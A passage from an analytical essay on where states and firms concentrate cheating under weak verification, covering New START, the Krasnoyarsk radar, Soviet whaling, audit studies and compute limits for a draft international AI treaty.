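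Schneider also says in the preface that in 2026 the State Department revealed that Russia had "likely" exceeded New START's central limits more than once in recent years. That would be a much stronger claim than the "may have" of January 2025, but Schneider gives no reference for it. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, had an obvious opportunity to make the charge the day after the treaty expired. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno (2026) complained of "serial Russian violations" and of weapons that the treaty left out, but did not accuse Russia of deploying too many warheads under New START.

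The department could establish only violations that Russia committed openly. Russia refused inspections, stopped sending data and would not attend meetings of the treaty's commission, which also made it easier to hide any other violation. The United States rejected Russia's claim that suspending the treaty released it from these duties.

### Spare warheads that both sides kept lawfully

New START limited deployed warheads, and both governments kept many more in storage. The Federation of American Scientists' *New START Data* (2017) estimated that Russia had 4,300 warheads in its military stockpile and the United States had 4,000, not counting retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. These figures include shorter-range weapons, which New START did not cover.

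Specialists call the ability to put stored warheads back on missiles *upload capacity*. Keeping this capacity was lawful, and each side knew the other had it. But loading a stored warhead onto a deployed missile could break the treaty if the total was already at 1,550.

The United States had room for many more warheads on its missiles. Its 400 deployed ICBMs each carried one warhead, and about half could carry three, which would raise the total to 800. Its submarine missiles carried four or five warheads on average but could take eight. The Federation of American Scientists calculates that filling the submarine missiles would add 800 to 900 warheads, but considers 400 to 500 a more realistic number. With every missile full, a submarine crew could not fire a small number of warheads at a single target.

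Bombers needed even less preparation. Both air forces kept bomber weapons in storage, and the Americans had up to 800 available, many of them at bomber bases. Crews could load those within days or weeks. New START would have counted each bomber as one warhead before and after loading, so secretly adding weapons was lawful on a bomber but a potential violation on a missile.

These reserves were much larger than any excess the State Department suspected. With such reserves, a government may have little need to cheat on a hidden quantity, because it can lawfully prepare for a rapid increase and wait for the treaty to end. New START slowed such an increase, though, by limiting non-deployed launchers. To comply, the United States had also disabled four missile tubes on each of its submarines. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million towards reopening them, but the work could start only after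 1 March 2026, when the treaty would no longer be in force.

DiNanno objected more strongly to the weapons New START did not cover. He said Russia had thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons and had broken political promises from the early 1990s to reduce them. He also complained about a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed torpedo. Russia's work on these weapons was lawful substitution under New START, even if it broke the older promises.

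### After the treaty expired

In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty ended, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but did not accept the offer before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. He said he wanted a new treaty instead.

A few days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, according to CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons*. DiNanno had already told the Conference on Disarmament that the United States could use its non-deployed nuclear capacity if the president ordered it. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate that Russia could move ahead in a race to load extra warheads. Arms Control Association's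 *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that she advised against starting such a race by ignoring the Russian offer.

Schneider, who opposed extending the treaty, wrote in June that the United States still appeared to be observing its limits. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, said that Washington was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads but had confirmed that it was ready to use its upload capacity, according to a Russian state media report (Mamrov 2026, *Гатилов*). Loading extra warheads would no longer violate any treaty, although Russia would break its conditional promise if it did so first. The lack of an announced increase is also weaker evidence that none has happened than it would have been before 2020, because neither side has inspectors who could count the other's warheads.

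Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Trump wants China to join the next treaty, but China has little reason to accept a limit. It has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each (The Brandon Sun, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026).

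## Violations in plain sight and other cases that test the pattern

The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk is the strongest evidence against the claim that cheating concentrates where rivals can't see it. Soviet officials broke the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty by constructing an enormous building that they expected American satellites to find.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty let each side defend two sites (one after 1974) against long-range missiles, but not its whole territory. Large radars would have been the slowest part of a nationwide defence to build. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) write in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* that a Soviet one usually took five to seven years. The treaty therefore required radars that warn of missile attack to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards, where they would be little use for guiding interceptors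 over the interior.

The Krasnoyarsk radar stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across about 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory. Its receiver building was about 82 metres tall and 150 metres long. Soviet leaders reportedly approved the radar in 1979, and work began in 1981 or 1982. American analysts did not find it until July 1983, probably because they had no particular reason to search that region.

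The Soviet early-warning network had a gap to the north-east. A radar at Norilsk, in the Arctic, could have closed it lawfully, but the builders would have had to work on permafrost without adequate road and rail links. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) quotes two former Soviet arms control experts, Savel'yev and Detinov, who wrote that the "economic rationale proved the determining factor" and that the defence minister and the General Staff tipped the balance. According to Koch and colleagues, former officials say that the government knew the Krasnoyarsk site would violate the treaty but expected Washington to treat this as a minor technical matter.

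Some American defence officials instead thought Moscow had chosen the site to help direct a nationwide missile defence, which would have been a much larger gain. Former Soviet officials have an obvious interest in the more innocent explanation. But Podvig and Woolf judge the radar unsuitable for directing a defence, and three members of Congress who visited it in 1987 largely agreed.

Soviet diplomats' cover story was that the radar tracked objects in space, a purpose the treaty exempted. Satellites could show where the radar stood, but its purpose was harder to establish. As with the SS-25, the Soviet argument relied on the feature that outsiders could observe least well. The argument was poor because a space-tracking radar points upwards and this one pointed towards the horizon. Soviet representatives eventually had to concede that it would be bad at tracking satellites.

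Soviet officials had already admitted more in private. Vitaly Katayev (1986), the party adviser whose papers (under the spelling Kataev) supplied Podvig's missile figures, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty. A Soviet paper of November 1987, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, answered the American charge by pointing to a new American radar in Greenland. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze was among its signers.

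In October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", openly violated the treaty. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reports that he implied the military had misled civilian leaders. The notes of 1986 and 1987 make this hard to believe, at least for the last few years before his speech. Still, the diplomatic consequences fell on a later government, because it wanted new agreements with Washington, rather than on the ministries that had saved money on construction.

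The United States never took a military step aimed at the radar. Reagan (1987), in *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*, called compliance "an essential prerequisite for future arms control agreements", but he signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles nine months later. Colin Powell, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told Reagan in July 1988 that the president's advisers were split over declaring a "material breach", which would have entitled Washington to suspend the ABM Treaty. Reagan did not declare one. The more effective pressure was probably the warning that START would be hard to conclude while the radar stood. Gorbachev agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar, which had never operated.

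The simple model of cheating used the same penalty for every limit, but the Soviet expectation of a mild response suggests that penalties can differ. If violations of one limit are ten times as likely to be detected as violations of another but bring only a tenth of the penalty, the two limits deter equally well. A government may therefore break a visible limit, expecting rivals to see the violation but do little about it.

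### The cap of 2,504 delivery vehicles

In its December 1985 directive, the White House charged that the Soviet Union had too many delivery vehicles, meaning missile launchers and heavy bombers. This charge seems to describe another violation in plain sight.

The case over the number of vehicles was much weaker than the one over the radar. SALT II set a ceiling of 2,400 vehicles, falling to 2,250 in 1981, but never entered into force. In the directive, the United States "interprets" the Soviet promise to respect the treaty as a cap of 2,504 vehicles, the number that existed at signing.

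The Press' *Arms experts fault report* (1985) quotes American officials who put the Soviet total only slightly over that number. They found an excess only because they rejected the Soviet claim that some old Bison bombers were now refuelling tankers. Both governments could see the aircraft but disagreed about whether they were bombers or tankers. An aide to Senator Dale Bumpers, who opposed Reagan's decision to exceed SALT II, said the Soviet Union had dismantled more than 500 missiles and bombers to stay within the treaty. Keeping a few old bombers was a small gain by comparison.

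Moscow also had little reason at first to fear punishment. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires* reported that Washington would keep observing the treaty despite the violations it alleged. After Reagan reversed that policy, the United States exceeded the limits in November 1986 by deploying its 131st cruise-missile bomber. The charge about numbers had made so little impression that the Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact* wrongly said the administration had never made it.

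### Germany stops hiding

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and abolished conscription. During the 1920s, Germany cheated mostly where the Allied control commissions found it hard to check. It developed tanks that it called tractors, disguised military aircraft as commercial ones and secretly trained pilots in the Soviet Union. It complied more readily when the Allies threatened to occupy territory, as they did in 1920 and 1921. This part of the record fits the concentration pattern well.

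In December 1926 Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, told the German parliament about the country's evasions, including its secret work with the Soviet Union. The Allies already knew most of it, and their commissions left on schedule in January 1927 with many violations unresolved.

Hitler continued to rearm secretly for two years, on a much larger scale, then publicly renounced the limits in March 1935. He restored conscription and announced an army of 500,000 men, five times the permitted number, while Hermann Göring announced an air force. Britain and France protested but took no action. In February they had offered Germany a new treaty with equal force limits, an offer that Koch and colleagues think may have emboldened Hitler. In June Britain signed the naval agreement that allowed Germany a larger fleet.

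A violator that expects no penalty has no reason to prefer limits that are hard to observe. Germany even benefited when others saw it rearming. Koch and colleagues cite the historian Barton Whaley, who found that German deception changed from hiding rearmament to hiding weakness. The French overestimated German strength, which helped Hitler when he sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936.

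Germany was no longer pretending to comply after March 1935, so its conduct from then on is weak evidence of where a government cheats when it still wants others to believe it is keeping a treaty. But it shows how quickly a government can go from hiding its violations to committing them openly.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

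In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. From 1984 onwards, American compliance reports accused Moscow of running an offensive programme, as Ford recounts, and the White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260* cited continued activity at suspect facilities in 1986. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, revealed much of the programme's extent when he defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

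The American suspicion was right, but the same reports also accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins for attacks in Southeast Asia. Many scientists later concluded that the yellow spots cited as evidence were bee droppings. Without inspections, American officials had trouble telling which accusations were sound.

The programme counts against SIPRI's view that important violations are hard to keep secret. It had been under way for more than a decade when SIPRI wrote in 1985 that nobody had yet discovered such a violation. Satellite photographs don't show whether a fermentation plant is making vaccines or weapons.

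Between 1988 and 1991 the Soviet Union destroyed its intermediate-range missiles under close inspection while continuing biological weapons work that inspectors could not check. This fits the pattern of cheating concentrating where limits cannot be verified, but it compares separate treaties rather than limits within one treaty. A total ban also makes any programme a violation, whereas SALT II allowed each side thousands of weapons.

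### North Korean enrichment

A country can get the material for a nuclear bomb by making plutonium in a reactor and separating it from the spent fuel in a chemical plant, or by enriching uranium in centrifuges. Satellites can detect the steam and heat from a working reactor, but a hall of centrifuges can fit inside an ordinary building or underground.

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor and related facilities at Yongbyon, where international inspectors installed seals and cameras. In return it received fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The United States, Japan and South Korea had spent almost $2.4 billion on this arrangement by the end of 2005, but neither reactor was completed.

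The framework explicitly mentioned only plutonium production. It banned enrichment indirectly, by requiring North Korea to implement a 1992 agreement with South Korea that ruled out enrichment.

North Korea kept its visible plutonium facilities frozen for eight years while it worked secretly on enrichment, probably with substantial help from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. American officials had evidence of the enrichment work but thought it was not very advanced. In October 2002 North Korea privately admitted the programme to an American delegation, then denied it for years. The United States and its partners stopped supplying fuel oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003.

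In 2008 North Korea submitted a nuclear declaration that left out enrichment, though Koch and colleagues cite a report that its pages carried traces of enriched uranium. The scale of the enrichment program became clear only when North Korea chose to show it in 2010, giving Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, a tour of a plant with 2,000 centrifuges.

North Korea could expect to survive the penalties because its rulers passed the hardship of sanctions on to the population and China kept trading with the country. The rulers also expected, correctly, that other governments would offer concessions to restart talks.

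The case may also be an example of shift, since a bomb can use either plutonium or enriched uranium. Most accounts date Khan's main help to the later 1990s, after the freeze. But North Korea kept enriching uranium after it restarted plutonium production in 2003, so it may have wanted both routes from the start. The United States pursued both during the Second World War, when no treaty restricted either.

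### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspections ended in May 2001. According to Ford, Russia probably began developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s and started flight tests in 2008.

A cruise missile's range depends largely on how much fuel it holds, so an observer can't determine it by looking at a parked launcher. In February 2014 Schneider argued from photographs and Russian press reports that the offending missile was "almost certainly" the R-500. The United States later identified it as the 9M729, a related missile.

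Flight tests are much easier to observe, but the way Russia ran its tests made them hard to interpret. Podvig and Woolf explain that the treaty allowed tests of sea-launched and air-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land, even at long range. American officials concluded that Russia had first flown the 9M729 more than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then a shorter distance from the mobile launcher it would use in service. Each test could look lawful unless an observer knew that both involved the same missile, which Russia apparently denied.

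The United States raised the matter privately in May 2013 and publicly in 2014, but did not name the missile until late 2017 or describe the tests until November 2018. It showed evidence to some allies but never published it. Russia kept denying the charge and deployed several battalions of the missile. The treaty ended in August 2019.

Meanwhile, Russia was complying with New START, which had inspections. This fits the pattern of cheating concentrating where limits cannot be verified, but Russia also had more to gain from breaking the INF Treaty than from breaking New START. Its defence minister called the INF Treaty a "Cold War relic" in 2007. Schneider suggests that Russia cheated instead of withdrawing because open withdrawal would have brought criticism and freed the United States to deploy similar missiles. Michael Krepon of Arms Control Wonk guesses that the Russian General Staff wanted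 to recover what Gorbachev had conceded.

The end of inspections was probably not decisive, because inspectors might have missed the 9M729 even if they had stayed. Podvig and Woolf point out that the treaty's procedures served to confirm the destruction of old missiles and could not establish the characteristics of new ones.

### Which explanations fit

| Case | Value of the violation | Observability | Clarity of the rule | Outcome |
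|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Cheaper construction, possibly more | Site very high, purpose lower | Clear, with an exemption for space tracking | Soviet admission in 1989, then dismantlement |
| 2,504 cap | A few old bombers | High | Low, because the cap and the status of tankers were in dispute | United States abandoned SALT II limits in 1986 |
| German rearmament, 1935 | Very high | Public by choice | Clear | Versailles limits collapsed |
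| Soviet biological weapons | Disputed, though Soviet planners invested heavily | Very low | Clear on weapons, but defensive research allowed | Defector's account in 1989, Russian admission in 1992 |
| North Korean enrichment | Very high | Very low | Explicit in 1992, indirect in 1994 | Agreed Framework collapsed in 2002–03 |
| 9M729 | High | Tests high, range of a parked missile very low | Clear limit, vague definition of cruise missile range | INF Treaty ended in 2019 |

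North Korea is the best case for testing whether states concentrate their cheating where limits can't be verified or simply cheat wherever they gain most. Yongbyon already had a reactor and a stock of spent fuel, so breaking the freeze would have been the quicker way to get material for a bomb. North Korea instead spent years on a slower method that inspectors could not see. The same agreement restricted both activities, which makes this comparison more useful than the Soviet one between biological weapons and missiles.

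High value explains why Germany rearmed, but not why the Soviet Union risked a major arms treaty to make a radar cheaper to build. Vague wording explains most of the dispute over the 2,504 cap, and it made the argument about the 9M729 missile harder to settle. Drift might explain a few surplus bombers, but not a centrifuge plant, which a government has to decide to build.

Expected punishment helps explain all three violations in plain sight, but it can also be used to explain away any case that does not fit the pattern. The explanation is circular if we infer that a government expected a mild response merely because it broke a visible limit. We have independent evidence of what the government expected in two of the cases: testimony from former Soviet officials about Krasnoyarsk, and the Allied offer that preceded Hitler's announcement in Germany. We have no comparable evidence of what Moscow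 expected when it kept its old bombers.

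## Audits and records that show where cheating moved

In arms control, checking has rarely become much better or worse while a treaty was in force, and outsiders seldom learn how much cheating occurred. Economists have studied similar choices by taxpayers, importers and local officials. There, a stricter check can affect thousands of people on a known date, and researchers can measure what they do next. Unusually full records also exist of what a violator of one international treaty, on whaling, actually did.

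### Checks that moved the cheating

Companies in Ecuador pay tax on their profit, which is revenue minus costs. In 2011 the tax office began systematically checking companies' declared revenue against information from their customers, banks and credit card records. It had much less complete information on costs. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied almost 8,000 emails in which the office asked companies to correct old tax returns that declared too little revenue. Those business years were over, so the companies could change only what they reported.

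Only 11 to 19 per cent of companies, depending on the tax year, filed a correction after receiving the email. Companies that raised their declared revenue did so by 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy when the email stated the tax office's figure, but by only 36 cents when it gave no figure. They seem to have admitted little more than they thought the office could prove.

The companies that responded to the tax office's emails also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue. The item they changed most often was "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to verify. Hiding a dollar of revenue saves a tax evader as much tax as inventing a dollar of costs, so the two are nearly perfect substitutes. The emails brought in about $2 million. If the companies that responded had matched the office's revenue figures and left their costs unchanged, they would have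 owed around $23 million more.

Nobody measured the companies' true costs, and some of the added costs may have been genuine. Auditors looked for low profits relative to revenue, so a company could avoid attention by understating both revenue and costs. But honest correction cannot easily explain the whole pattern, because 28 per cent of the companies that received an email had originally declared no revenue. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the new costs were probably fake.

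Yang (2008) found in *Can Enforcement Backfire?* that importers in the Philippines responded to a new check in much the same way. Private inspectors valued goods from nine Asian countries before shipment but skipped any shipment declared at less than $5,000, so importers split up their shipments or understated their value. During 1990 the government lowered the threshold to $500. Yang used goods from other countries, which needed no such inspection at the time, as a comparison group.

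Compared with that group, shipments declared at $500 to $5,000 fell by 1.7 percentage points as a share of imports from the nine countries. Shipments to export processing zones, where manufacturers could import materials without duty or inspection, rose by 2.7 points. Yang detected no change in total avoidance of duties. The government lost an estimated $36.8 million over 15 months, because it paid for more inspections and collected less duty on the goods that moved to the zones. The shift was generally larger for products with higher tariffs, which suggests that importers were avoiding the duty and not just the inspection. Some may have moved their factories into the zones, which would be lawful substitution.

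Yang's explanation includes the cost of setting up a new method of cheating, which the simple model left out. An importer needed a presence in a zone, or a partner there, but could then bring in goods with little scrutiny. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an importer owes 10 in duty and avoids a share s of it. The old method costs 10s², so the importer does best by avoiding half the duty, for a gain of 2.5. The zone method costs 6s² plus 2 to set up, and its best gain is 2.2. If stricter inspection raises the cost of the old method to 12s², its best gain falls to 2.1. The importer then switches to the zone and avoids 83 per cent of the duty instead of 50.

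### Checks that mostly reduced it

Yang notes that earlier studies of crime usually found little or no displacement. DiNardo and Lemieux, for example, found only a small shift from alcohol to marijuana when American states raised their drinking ages. Yang expects more displacement when the authorities target just one of several ways to break a rule, as they did in the Philippines.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road with sand, rocks and gravel. Olken randomly selected 283 of them and told them before construction began that government auditors would check the project. The others kept the usual chance of an audit, about 4 per cent. Engineers later dug samples from the roads, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken used this information to estimate what each road had actually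 cost. The team also built test roads to measure how much material is normally lost in honest construction.

In the villages without the extra audits, 27.7 per cent of the reported spending on the roads was missing. Officials could have inflated either the prices or the quantities on their bills, but the prices they reported were close to the real ones, and false quantities accounted for the whole gap. An auditor can ask a supplier what gravel costs but can't easily see how much of it is in a road. Overstating the price or the quantity by 10 per cent brings in the same amount of money, so this is unusually clear evidence that officials concentrated their cheating where it was harder to detect. The evidence from warships is less clear because tonnage was both hard to verify and the most valuable limit to exceed.

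The audits reduced the missing share to 19.2 per cent. The reduction falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but meets it when Olken includes related work such as culverts and retaining walls.

The auditors did not check who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of village officials became 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely. The average for all households was 30 per cent. Officials may have switched from theft to favouritism, but Olken warns that they may have hired relatives because they trusted them to do good work. Favouritism is made more likely by the findings that villagers with many other social ties saw no comparable increase and that officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. But the relatives presumably did some work for their wages,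 and unskilled labour made up only a fifth of spending on the roads, so the extra jobs probably replaced a small part of what the officials had lost.

Olken also tested inviting hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials had to account for the money. The share of labour spending that went missing fell from 37 to 18 per cent. The share for materials hardly changed (21 per cent without the invitations and 22 per cent with them), and relatives did not get significantly more jobs. Better checking of wages therefore reduced cheating on wages without clearly shifting it to materials or jobs for relatives, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small shift. Total missing spending barely fell, because most of the money went on materials.

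### Governments that prefer less visible barriers

Governments can protect domestic producers with tariffs, which are easy to see, or with rules whose effect on trade is harder to recognise. Across 75 countries in the 1990s, democracy led to lower tariffs but higher barriers of other kinds, such as quotas. The increase was greatest for product standards, which are probably less visible than tariffs or quotas. Elected politicians can thus appear to favour free trade while protecting domestic industries.

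Kono, a political scientist, later studied government purchasing and imports in 138 countries between 1990 and 2008. The results suggest that studies of how democracy affects trade must also look at barriers behind the border.

This is evidence of concentration, since protection is greatest where voters are least likely to notice it. It is weaker evidence of shift than the Philippine study, because it compares countries rather than following one government as its tariffs become more visible. Many of these barriers are also lawful, or at most circumvent trade agreements.

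### What Soviet whalers reported and what they killed

Under a convention signed in 1946, the International Whaling Commission limited how many whales fleets could catch, protected some species completely, and banned killing undersized whales and nursing females. Governments reported their own catches. Starting in 1948, the Soviet Union broke these rules on a huge scale for about three decades.

Soviet biologists preserved secret records of the true catches, and researchers have used them to replace most of the false figures for the Southern Hemisphere, according to *Illegal Soviet Whaling* (2016). Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, also draw on declassified industry reports and interviews with former whalers. They estimate that Soviet whalers killed about 534,000 whales and did not report 179,000 of them.

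| Species and region | Reported | Actual | Actual ÷ reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right whale, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 | 842 |
| Right whale, North Pacific | 11 | 681 | 62 |
| Humpback, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 | 18 |
| Blue, Antarctic | 3,651 | 13,035 | 3.6 |
| Minke, Antarctic | 17,079 | 49,905 | 2.9 |
| Sperm, Antarctic | 74,834 | 116,147 | 1.6 |
| Sperm, North Pacific | 132,505 | 157,680 | 1.2 |
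| Fin, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 | 0.8 |
| Sei, North Pacific | 11,363 | 7,698 | 0.7 |

The whalers falsified the figures for right whales by the largest proportion and those for Antarctic humpbacks by the largest number. These species had the strictest limits, so honest reports would have revealed violations. The convention protected right whales completely, and the commission tightly restricted humpback hunting in the Antarctic and banned it throughout the Southern Hemisphere in 1963. Differences in observability do not explain this pattern well, because without foreign observers the whalers could hide one species about as easily as another.

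Soviet catches of sperm whales in the North Pacific better fit the claim that cheating concentrates on the limits that can't be verified. The Soviet Union understated the number caught by 16 per cent, but it routinely falsified their sex and length, reporting large males when the whalers had killed undersized females. Foreigners could check the number of whales at least roughly against the oil and other products sold abroad, but nobody could measure a whale once the crew had cut it up. One fleet's own inspectors reported that 73 per cent of the whales caught on its 1966 voyage were taken in violation of the rules.

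The need to match catches with products may also explain why the Soviet Union reported more fin and sei whales than it killed in some regions. Ivashchenko and Clapham consider this possible but say the reasons are unclear.

Because the false Soviet figures suggested that whalers were killing too many male sperm whales, the commission lowered the species' minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres. It wanted whalers to take more females, but the females were already badly depleted.

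Many people at the commission knew that Soviet whaling was illegal, but they probably did not know its scale. The Soviet Union resisted international observers for years, and the commission introduced them only in 1972. Ivashchenko and Clapham say that large-scale unrestricted catches then stopped, although some fleets falsified data for a few more years. *Soviet illegal whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) notes that illegal catches continued with observers on board. According to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*, Soviet whalers illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the first year with observers, and crews distracted the observer while they cut up a forbidden whale.

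Observers therefore seem to have greatly reduced the cheating, but other changes may also have contributed. By then whales were scarce, and two of the Soviet factory fleets had already stopped whaling. The published totals combine the years before and after 1972, so they cannot show whether the remaining cheating moved from one rule to another.

### How far governments resemble firms and officials

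Ecuadorian companies replaced almost all the revenue they could no longer hide with false costs, because one could substitute for the other dollar for dollar. Treaty limits are rarely so interchangeable. Extra armour, for example, gives a cruiser only some of the benefit of a larger gun. Governments that face a stricter check on one limit are therefore more likely to behave like the Indonesian officials, who recovered only part of what they had lost, than like the Ecuadorian companies.

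Courts did little in these cases, so it matters less that companies and village officials are subject to them while governments that break a treaty usually are not. Ecuador could not prosecute a company for ignoring an email, and Indonesian village officials rarely faced prosecution. Auditors found fault in 90 per cent of the Indonesian villages, but mostly with missing paperwork and neglected procedures, which did not prove theft. The main penalties were embarrassment and lost votes. Olken estimates that audits cut the missing share to 6 per cent where the village head faced an election within two years. A government also cares about its reputation, but its voters may approve of breaking a treaty with a rival.

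A larger difference is that importers act more often than governments design weapons. Importers send shipments all the time and soon learn which route works, so the Philippine shift appeared within months. A navy may design only a few classes of ship in a decade, and Soviet engineers had begun work on the SS-19 and SS-25 before the treaties that restricted them. If better checking moves a government's cheating to another limit, the change may not appear until the next generation of weapons.

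Governments also have much more at stake than importers, which could make them either more or less likely to shift to another way of cheating. In the Philippines, importers were more likely to switch when they had more duty to avoid, because a large saving justified the expense of setting up a new route. By that reasoning, a government that badly wants a weapon will pay for a hidden way to get it, as North Korea did with its centrifuges. But a government also has more to lose if rivals discover the new route, so it may give up the plan.

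The people who carry out a violation may have their own, smaller stakes in it. Soviet whalers earned bonuses of 25 to 60 per cent of their salary for meeting production targets, and a successful year usually raised the next year's target. In 1968 one fleet received two telegrams from Moscow at the same time, one objecting to illegal catches and the other asking for an extra 12,000 tons of raw products. The inspectors on board first issued strict warnings, and catches fell sharply. The inspectors later received instructions to help the fleet meet its target.

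## Training compute as the visible limit in AI agreements

As of December 2026, no binding international agreement limits AI training, so no government has been able to violate one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that leading AI companies have sometimes fallen short of their voluntary safety commitments.

So far, the United States and China have only talked about AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that Beijing announced a dialogue on AI as an outcome of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, though Washington at first issued no matching statement. In September the two governments agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert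 system for AI safety*). Leaders also discussed AI during Xi's three-day visit to the White House that month (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #82*). By November, Brookings was advertising a public discussion of the formal dialogue and an emergency channel for incidents (*What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, 2026), but neither of these limits what a country may train.

### A draft treaty with numbers

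The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. In November 2025 it published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft treaty that would put the United States and China in charge and set four numerical limits.

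| Activity | Threshold | Rule above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | 10²² FLOP | Report in advance and obtain approval |
| Training a new model | 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training | 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping AI chips together | 16 H100-equivalents | Declare the chips and accept monitoring |

Post-training is further training of an existing model, and the draft includes in this any training of a model that predates the treaty. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical staff. Both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing.

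The ban starts below the scale of leading models, even those of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent because it also set limits below what the parties already had. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before the model is trained.

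A compute limit needs a rule for counting operations, just as the naval limits needed a rule for what to include in a ship's weight. Chips can perform arithmetic in 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as in 16-bit numbers, but less precisely, and a developer could argue that 8-bit operations should count for less. The draft counts either the total number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. This definition is fairly exact and leaves less room for argument than the early nuclear treaties did.

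### Why chips are traceable

An AI chip is much easier to move than a missile silo, but large-scale training requires running thousands of chips for weeks. An H100 can draw about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need roughly 70 megawatts, plus more for cooling. A data centre of that size is a conspicuous building with a large power supply, and many suppliers know about it.

Governments could also track chips from the factory. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed to produce these processors, and two or three companies dominate the supply of the special memory. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists this concentration among the reasons to base verification on compute, along with the fact that compute can be quantified. China's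 growing chip industry makes the supply chain less concentrated, but a secret chip factory would still be much harder to build than a secret data centre.

This is why Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of relying on spotting hidden data centres. Inspectors would locate the chips, or watch them leave the factory, and then make sure they stay monitored. INF Treaty inspectors did something similar at the gates of missile factories.

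Chips sold before the treaty are harder to monitor. The draft would give each government 120 days to find and declare its clusters, then require an updated list at least every 90 days and 14 days' notice of any transfer. Scher and colleagues reject the easier option of monitoring only new chips. New chips might soon outnumber the old ones, but a violator needs only enough unmonitored chips for one training run.

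SALT I could limit missile silos by counting them because a silo has a single purpose. An AI data centre, however, can serve customers one week and train a forbidden model the next, and it looks much the same from orbit either way. Satellites can show how much a data centre might compute, just as they can show how many missiles a country might launch. They cannot show what the data centre is computing, any more than they can show the warheads under a missile's nose cone.

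### How large a forbidden cluster would be

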